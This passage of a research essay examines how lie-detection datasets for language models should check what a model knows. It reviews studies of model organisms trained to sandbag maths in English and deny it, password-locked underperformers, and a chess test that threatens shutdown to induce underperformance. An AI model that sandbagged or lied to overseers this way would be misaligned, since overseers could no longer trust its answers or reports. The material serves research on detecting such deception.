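Cooney and colleagues' own dataset, Varied Deception (2026), avoids this by using trivia questions from which Claude Opus 4.6 had removed wrong and ambiguous answers. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, then paired it with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stand by its lie when challenged. They do not report how much reasoning they allowed the model when checking its answers. The amount matters less for trivia than for arithmetic, though some trivia questions require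 a model to combine two facts.

| Dataset | Evidence that the model knew | Same room to reason when lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | One right answer to the plain question | No, some lying prompts added reasoning |
| MASK | Three neutral answers that agree, and two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims | Not reported |
| Liars' Bench, harmful questions | Right answers to several harmless phrasings | Only if those phrasings also demanded a single letter |
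| Varied Deception | A right answer under a neutral prompt | Not reported |

### Knowing in any context or in the same one

These methods differ because researchers disagree about what the check should establish. Cooney and colleagues point out that some papers, including Liars' Bench, treat a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, because a detector is meant to pick up a signal that goes with lying.

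For most trivia, the two rules give the same result. A model that can name the developer of Windows 95 under a neutral prompt can presumably still do so when told to lie. The results can differ for reasoning-only questions. If a model reaches 236,654 when it writes out its reasoning, it holds the right belief in that context, so its direct answer of 236,254 is a lie under the any-context rule. Under the same-context rule, the direct answer is a lie only if the model believed it was wrong when writing it.

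The difference could affect most of a dataset. At the rates Kurtulush measured on GSM8K, about 911 of every 1,000 problems would pass a knowledge check that allowed reasoning, but the model would answer at most 231 of them correctly without reasoning. If it then had to answer directly under pressure, the any-context rule would count every wrong answer to the 911 as a lie. For at least 680 of those problems, or about three quarters, the model would not have shown that it could answer correctly without reasoning, even when it was not under pressure.

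There is a practical argument for the any-context rule. Smith and colleagues observe that a model keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned about it, so researchers have to infer what it believes from its behaviour in other contexts. Varied Deception relies on the same kind of inference. This argument shows that evidence from another context is necessary, but the inference is still unsafe when the model had a scratchpad in that context and not when it gave the false answer. The same-context rule is clearly better for training a detector, because a probe trained on those 680 problems would learn to classify ordinary arithmetic mistakes as lies.

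### A model trained to find the answer and misstate it

One way to satisfy both rules is to have the model work out the truth and contradict it in a single reply. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to do something like this, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. These are called *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.

One type is a maths sandbagger, which is supposed to answer maths questions wrongly in English and do its best in every other language. When asked in English, it should reason carefully, as an expert would, state in its reasoning that it wants to underperform, and choose the most plausible-looking mistake. It then gives the wrong answer without telling the user any of this. Cooney and colleagues exempted very simple sums, but if the model did not treat 347 × 682 as one of those, it would reach 236,654 in its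 reasoning, settle on something like a lost carry, and reply 236,254, whereas a user who asked in Spanish would get 236,654.

To train it, they put these instructions in a prompt and collected the original model's replies to about 2,000 questions, along with some ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the replies. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the questions and corrected replies, so that it would behave this way without the instructions.

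In such a reply, the knowledge and the lie share the same context and the same reasoning budget. But the reasoning may not be genuine. Because the training examples included written reasoning, the model may have learned to recite a plan to underperform, just as another model might learn to recite a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the sandbaggers on questions unlike those in their training, including a maths problem worded as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. On average, the sandbaggers reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of these questions.

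This is good evidence that the habit extends beyond the training examples. However, the 94% rate measures how often the models wrote about sandbagging, not how often they found the right answer. A model could decide to underperform and then miscalculate the product by accident. A researcher would still want to see the correct product, 236,654, in the reasoning before calling 236,254 a lie about a product the model knew.

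The lies that the detectors had to catch also seem to have been false claims about the model's own behaviour, not false products. Cooney and colleagues describe test questions that ask the model directly whether it underperforms on maths in English, which it denies.

Other sandbagging models are trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. In one set that Taylor and colleagues built in 2025, Llama 3.3 70B imitates Llama 3.1 8B. Such a model may reply 236,254 because the smaller model would, without needing to compute the right product. It might answer correctly with the password, so its wrong answer counts as a lie under the any-context rule, but not under the same-context rule unless there is further evidence. Taylor and colleagues say their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

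Asking such a model whether it sandbags doesn't settle the matter either. Cooney and colleagues put 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had none of the behaviours. For each behaviour, 7 or 8 of its 40 answers were confessions, compared with at most 1 in 40 for the two Qwen models.

### Why reading the reasoning comes out ahead

Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors on Varied Deception and on their trained models:

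- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole exchange, including the written reasoning but not the instructions to lie, and grades how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe reads activations while the model replies. Its training examples are true and false statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the point where the model answers the question "did you lie?".
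- The unrelated-questions classifier, based on the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it correctly passes as honest. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures for the last three detectors are medians. The judge's two figures for prompted lies are for the two original Qwen models.

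| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Only the judge still worked well on the trained models, but the way Cooney and colleagues chose the examples gave it an advantage. They removed any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so every remaining lie came with written evidence of that belief. The judge was the only detector that read this evidence.

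The judge also does badly when there is no such evidence. On Varied Deception, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60 for four older Llama and Gemma models that do not reason before replying. GPT-5.5 Pro presumably knew most of the trivia answers, but it could use them only to tell that a reply was false, not whether the model was lying. It would have the same problem with a direct answer of 236,254.

The probes' poor results are harder to interpret. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a Qwen model hide its belief about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training seems to have weakened that probe. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed close to chance even with the prompt, so they may not work on this kind of lie.

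### A chess problem and a second look at the labels

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. One setting poses the same problem as multiplication, because the model has to work out the right answer. The model sees a chess position and has to say which of two moves leads to checkmate in two. In the published example, the right move gives up the queen on h6. The black king has to take it, and White's rook then mates on h3.

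In the pressure condition, the prompt tells the model that its playing strength is rated at 1160 and that its developers will shut it down and delete it if the rating passes 1200. In the example, the model picks the right move without this threat but a wrong one with it. Both times it gives only the move, with no visible working, so the reasoning budgets appear to match.

Even with matched budgets, a model that can't solve the problem and guesses independently each time will answer correctly without the threat and incorrectly with it in one case out of four. A model may also get the first answer right by choosing the queen move because it captures a pawn and gives check, without seeing the mate.

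The prompt without the threat is not strictly neutral either, since it describes the model as a player rated above 1800. A model told it is rated 1160 may imitate a weaker player and never look for the mate, like the sandbaggers that imitate a smaller model. Asking the chess question several times with no rating would better indicate what the model can see at once.

Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changed labels concerned sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. Models sometimes change their answers at random when a prompt changes, and every random change towards the user's view had been labelled a lie. In a related setting, where the model judged statements presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

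GPT-5 was a reasonable reviewer, but its judgments don't establish what other models believe. It agreed with a human annotator on about 90% of a small sample of sandbagging examples and 70% of the examples in which models misdescribed their reasoning. Its instructions excluded honest mistakes but counted any denial of an ability the model clearly had as a lie. For a reasoning-only question, this is close to the any-context rule, because the evidence of the ability may come from a reply with written steps.

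The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had seen, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes or sincere changes of belief, in which case the lies would have no common feature for the detectors to learn. Another possible explanation is that the model failed to find the mate in some of the chess "lies".

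### When the prompt changes the belief

A model's knowledge can differ between the check and the lie because of a mismatch in reasoning, or because the pressured prompt changes what the model believes. As an example of the second, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. A dataset that had recorded Gemini's usual answer would label the claim a lie, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have accepted that it was Qwen.

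Cooney and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only following instructions. In that case, telling it to pretend to be Qwen should have worked equally well, but it did not. Gemini also dropped the roles in MASK's prompts almost every time they told it to stop roleplaying. This suggests that some prompts change a model's beliefs, while others only get it to play a role. They accept that roleplay may have changed beliefs in Varied Deception too, so they use that dataset mainly to compare detectors.

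Arithmetic is less exposed to this problem, because a prompt can more easily change what a model believes its name is than what it believes 7 × 8 equals. But a prompt can still supply a false intermediate result or change what the model takes the task to be. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger learns that the trigger changes which answer is right.

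Written reasoning can settle many of these cases. Smith and colleagues accept that, for the models of 2025, it is generally safe to label a transcript as deceptive when the model states its intention to deceive. They object to labeling every reply without such a statement as honest, because researchers then can't tell whether a detector is picking up deception or only deceptive language. Future models may also deceive without writing their plans down, especially as they become able to do more within one forward pass.

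This problem already occurs when a model answers directly. The model writes no reasoning to read, so this method would label every false answer honest, even if the model had computed 236,654 and then changed a digit.

### Reasoning also changes whether a model is honest

Running the same pressured prompts with reasoning off and then on would not isolate the effect of knowledge, because reasoning affects a model's choices as well as its arithmetic. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either chose immediately or first wrote a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64.

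The models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they chose immediately. They were more likely to choose it when they wrote first, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. None of these dilemmas required a calculation, so the increase in honesty did not come from working out a fact.

The arguments in the reasoning do not fully explain the change. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision, then predicted the choice. It correctly predicted about 97% of honest choices and 53% of deceptive ones, the latter being close to guessing. Deceptive choices also flipped more often than honest ones when Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, sampled the reasoning again or added random noise to the activations. They suggest that writing at length gives a model more chances to move away from a deceptive choice.

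Yuan and colleagues measured what the models recommended to a user, not whether the models stated falsehoods, so the effect may differ in size or direction for a false product. GPT-3.5 lied more when Pacchiardi and colleagues used prompts that showed it how to think before lying. Those prompts also ordered the model to lie, while Yuan and colleagues left the choice open.

Suppose a model under pressure gets 90 out of 100 products wrong when it must answer directly, and 30 when it may reason first. Some of the 60 extra right answers may come from working out the product, and some from choosing to be honest. The researcher can estimate the second effect with easy products such as 7 × 8, which the model gets right under a neutral prompt with or without reasoning. If under pressure it misstates 50 out of 100 of these when it answers directly and 30 when it reasons, it has become less willing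 to lie, because it knew the answers both times.

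## How should questions that need working out be labelled?

Many of these labelling errors arise because researchers check what a model knows under one condition and collect its false answers under another. They can prevent this by testing every question under both conditions before applying any pressure:

1. Under a neutral prompt, ask each question ten times for a direct answer and ten times with room for written reasoning, varying the wording.
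2. Call a question *known directly* if all ten direct answers are right. Otherwise, call it *reasoning-only* if at least nine of the ten reasoned answers are right, and *not known* if fewer are.
3. Ask the question under a pressured prompt, and record whether the model replied directly or reasoned first.
4. Judge a wrong reply by the condition in which the model gave it. A wrong direct answer is a probable lie only if the question is known directly.

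The neutral prompt gives the model no reason to hide the answer, and repeating the question helps to rule out luck. The model has to answer both with and without reasoning, because succeeding with reasoning doesn't show that it can succeed without it. Lying depends on what a speaker believes while speaking, so the last step judges a direct answer with a reasoning budget of zero. The direct test is the stricter of the two because if the model passes it, a later wrong answer counts as a lie.

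Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, sorted facts from Wikipedia in much the same way. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts, eight times per question, with reasoning off and on. A model counted as knowing a fact if it answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions asked for the fact in one direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in the other, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

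About 15% of the facts were reasoning-only for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5, although none required several steps to work out. One reason is that reasoning can help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) took the related facts that a model had written in its reasoning and put them in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model recovered most of the benefit. Researchers who collect lies about trivia therefore also need to separate reasoning-only questions from the rest.

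Calderon and colleagues also found that models lost some facts when they reasoned. A question about one of these facts can still be used to label direct answers, but not reasoned ones.

### A thousand products

Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 multiplication problems for a model into 400 that are known directly, 550 that are reasoning-only and 50 that are not known. The researcher then pressures the model and demands direct answers. The model lies about 100 of the 400 products it knows and gets the other 300 right. It gets the remaining 600 wrong, as it would have without pressure.

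| Products | Wrong answers under pressure | "Lies" if the check allowed reasoning | "Lies" if the check was direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 known directly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 550 reasoning-only | 550 | 550 | 0 |
| 50 not known | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 700 | 650 | 100 |

If the knowledge check allowed reasoning, the dataset contains 650 "lies", of which 550 are ordinary errors. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 100 real lies, so it would appear to catch only about 15% of the total. *Did you lie?* warns that wrong labels can keep even a perfect detector from a perfect score.

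They also make a bad detector look good. A program that knows the right products and flags every wrong answer is only checking facts, but it would catch all 650 supposed lies. The table compares the two by balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Labels from the reasoning check | Labels from the direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lie detector | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Flags every wrong answer | 0.93 | 0.67 |

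A researcher using the first set of labels would choose the fact-checker.

### How many right answers are enough

One right answer under a neutral prompt is weak evidence that a model knows the answer directly. Suppose a model never tries to deceive anyone and gets a particular multiplication problem right 60% of the time when it answers directly. The chance that it is right in the neutral check and then wrong under pressure is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and the researcher would record each such case as a lie.

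If the researcher requires *n* right answers out of *n*, and the model is right with probability *p* each time, the chance of a false "lie" becomes:

*pⁿ*(1 − *p*)

For five right out of five, this is 0.6⁵ × 0.4, or about 3%. But other products may be riskier. The formula gives its largest value when *p* = *n*/(*n* + 1), because a model that is usually right often passes the check but still sometimes gets the answer wrong.

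| Right answers required | Chance of a false "lie" if the model is right 60% of the time | Highest chance for any *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 24% | 25% |
| 5 out of 5 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 20 out of 20 | Under 0.01% | 1.8% |

A majority rule is much less safe. If the researcher asks eight times and requires more than half of the answers to be right, as Calderon and colleagues did, the 60% product passes about 59% of the time. The chance of a false "lie" is then 0.59 × 0.4, or 24%, the same as with a single check. The rule worked well for Calderon and colleagues because they were estimating what share of facts a model knows, and eight answers per question were enough to get within about half a percentage point. It isn't suitable for deciding whether one particular answer was a lie.

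These figures hold only if each answer is independent of the others. But a model might get a product right every time with one wording and fail with another, so the neutral questions should vary in wording.

The researcher can estimate how many false "lies" remain by repeating all the questions that passed the check, using a neutral prompt. If the model gets 4 of the 400 known products wrong, about 4 of the 100 supposed lies are probably slips. If it gets 40 wrong, the check was too lenient.

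### Degrees of knowing

Knowledge labels can have degrees. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four categories to identify which were new to a Google model, PaLM 2-S. They put each question in ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 more generated with some randomness.

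The last column below gives the model's accuracy on each category after they had briefly trained it on a natural mix of such questions.

| Category | Definition | Share of questions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is right in all ten prompts | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | The top answer is right in some prompts | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | The top answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | 17% | 14.1% |
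| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | 1.8% |

The later accuracy figures suggest that the categories capture real differences. Only "highly known" is strict enough for labelling lies, because the model got about a third of the "maybe known" questions wrong with no reason to deceive anyone, and it normally answers "weakly known" questions wrongly.

Gekhman and colleagues counted all three upper categories as known, reasoning that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. This suited their aim of identifying facts that were completely new to the model. A researcher labelling lies instead needs to identify facts that the model reliably knows. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, a 2025 paper, uses a simpler version with three categories, for facts that a model gets right always, sometimes or never. For direct answers, a researcher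 could use the "always" questions to collect lies and the "never" questions to collect errors, and drop the "sometimes" questions.

A model that never gives the correct answer during testing may still know it. Using fewer than ten prompts put more questions that the model could answer into the "unknown" category. Even ten prompts can miss the kind of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe. The four categories also leave out written reasoning, so a product that the model can calculate only by writing out its reasoning would probably count as unknown. A researcher who also wants to label reasoned replies has to grade them separately.

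### Matching the prompts

The neutral and pressured prompts should differ only in the pressure. Suppose a pressured prompt asks the model to act as a sales clerk quoting a price for 347 machines at £682 each. The company will lose the contract if the total is above £236,500. The model must reply with only the number, and it quotes £236,254.

"What is 347 × 682?" is a poor neutral version of this prompt because it is much shorter and leaves out the figure of £236,500, which could influence the model's estimate. A better version keeps the clerk, the machines and the demand for only a number, but says that the customer has already signed and that last year's order came to £236,500. If the model reliably answers £236,654 to this version, the lower quote is good evidence of a lie.

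The length of a prompt matters because meaningless filler can change what a model gets right without written reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested this on factual questions by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with having reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself made a difference. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

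The filler in that experiment stood where the reasoning would have been, so a long story in the prompt may have a different effect. If the story helps the model, it may know a product under pressure that it couldn't compute in the neutral check, and the researcher will mistake a lie for an error. If the story distracts the model, the researcher may make the opposite mistake.

When the pressured prompt is longer and no matching version is possible, the researcher can add irrelevant text to the neutral prompt until the lengths match. The researcher should drop any question whose answer the model knows directly with only one of the two neutral prompts, short or long.

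A pressured prompt can also change what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* therefore excludes prompts that present "new evidence" for a falsehood. In the sales example, the researcher must not tell the model that an accountant calculated the total as £236,254, because the model might believe it. Smith and colleagues recommend trying closely related versions of a scenario to see how changes in a model's beliefs affect its actions. If the researcher can't tell whether a prompt changed the model's answer or its belief, they should drop the question.

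### Deliberate falsehoods on reasoning-only questions

The procedure counts a wrong direct answer to a reasoning-only question as an error. But a model can deliberately give a number it believes is wrong without having computed the right one. If any of the 550 errors in the invented example were deliberate, the direct check would have missed some lies.

When a prompt explicitly orders the model to answer falsely, its wrong direct answers to reasoning-only questions could plausibly be lies. The researcher should drop these answers, because labelling them either honest or lies would be careless.

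When the prompt only gives the model a reason to answer falsely, its mistakes may help the researcher label its answers. Suppose the last digit is wrong in 2 out of 100 direct answers under a neutral prompt and 60 out of 100 under pressure. Only about 2 of those 60 are likely to be ordinary slips, so the researcher can reasonably label answers with a wrong last digit as deliberate falsehoods. The other 40 could be either, so the researcher should drop them. The deliberate falsehoods are worth keeping separate from lies about products the model knows, because a probe for the right product would find it only in the second group.

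Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. *The MASK Benchmark* removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked about its earlier statements, and the model's admissions and denials matched the paper's labels in 83.6% of cases. But when a model can answer a question only by reasoning, it may discover its mistake only while answering the follow-up, and then truthfully report that its earlier answer was wrong.

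### Replies that reach the answer first

If a model reasons before it replies, that reasoning is better evidence of whether it had the answer than the earlier sorting. Suppose the model works out 236,654 and then tells the user 236,254. It had the right answer, even if it did not know it directly.

The reply is a lie if the model also writes that it intends to give the user a wrong number. If the model doesn't write this, the researcher should cut the reply just before the final answer and ask again several times without the pressure. If the model always gives 236,654, the original reply was probably a lie. If its answers vary, the researcher should drop the reply.

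*Did you lie?* advises care with this kind of test. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its belief, but starting it with part of the answer might. "The answer is 236" would therefore be a bad way to ask for this product.

If a model's reasoning produces 236,254 and the model reports it, the reply is an error, even if the model usually gets the product right. This doesn't apply if the model deliberately introduced the mistake while reasoning.

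Some models always reason before replying. *Did you lie?* could not switch this off in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example. These models can't answer directly, so the researcher has to judge every reply by its reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden, the researcher should drop wrong answers to reasoning-only questions.

### What the filtering costs

If a dataset keeps only the questions a model can answer directly, most of them will be easy. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro had evidently stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. In arithmetic, 300 × 682 is more likely to be kept than 347 × 682. A detector that works on the easy questions may not work on harder ones, where people could well need it most.

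*Did you lie?* also points out a circularity. Showing that a model believed the opposite of what it stated already means detecting a lie, so a carefully verified dataset contains only lies that some method can detect. Detectors may do worse on other lies.

The sorting also has to be done again for every model. Combining the categories of Calderon and colleagues into three gives very different results for the same facts:

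| Model | Known directly | Reasoning-only | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 9% | 55% |

Further training can change a model's results. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary training on new facts lowered a model's accuracy on facts it had known well by about 13 percentage points, to roughly 80%. Researchers who train a model to lie therefore can't reuse the original model's labels. They also need to check the trained model in a setting where it has no tendency to lie. For the model that fails maths questions only in English, they could ask the questions in Spanish.

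These tests take many replies. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model 170 times per question to sort facts into four categories, more than 15 million times in total. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about $500 for a frontier model. The procedure above needs only 20,000 replies for 1,000 products. The researcher can reduce that number by ending a question's direct test at the first wrong answer, since the question can then no longer count as known directly.

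The line between reasoning-only and not known is less certain than these percentages suggest, because it depends on how well the model reasons. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that, by default, the models don't reason about facts as well as they could. Confusing the two classes doesn't affect the labels for direct answers, since a wrong direct answer is normally an error in both.

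### Why reasoning-only questions are worth keeping

In the invented example, the 550 reasoning-only errors show that the program that only checks facts can't detect lies. Throwing out every question whose answer the model doesn't know directly would be simpler, but it would remove those errors and leave 300 right answers and 100 lies. Every wrong answer would then be a lie, so the program would get a perfect score.

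This is a practical problem for current detectors. *aletheia retrospective*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a lie-detection contest in July 2026 in which the group's entry led for most of the month. One version of its detector uses a small language model that first answers the user's question without seeing the suspected reply. The small model then lists the claims in the reply and judges whether the reply is deceptive, with instructions to count any confident false claim as deception. This version reached an average AUC of 0.926 without reading the suspect model's activations. EleutherAI itself asks how far this counts as lie detection. If the small model could do the multiplication, it would flag the wrong answer 236,254 as deceptive whether the suspect model had lied or made a carrying error.

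Questions that are not known would also produce honest errors, but reasoning-only questions allow a closer comparison between mistakes and lies. The same model can give the answer 236,254 by mistake when it answers directly, and as a lie after it has worked out 236,654. The two replies are identical, so a detector can't tell them apart by checking the number.

A detector could still score well without detecting lies if it labelled every reply that follows reasoning as a lie. The dataset therefore also needs honest replies after reasoning, and direct lies about products that the model knows at once. Researchers should report a detector's false alarms on reasoning-only errors separately, because an overall score can hide these false alarms if the dataset contains few such errors.
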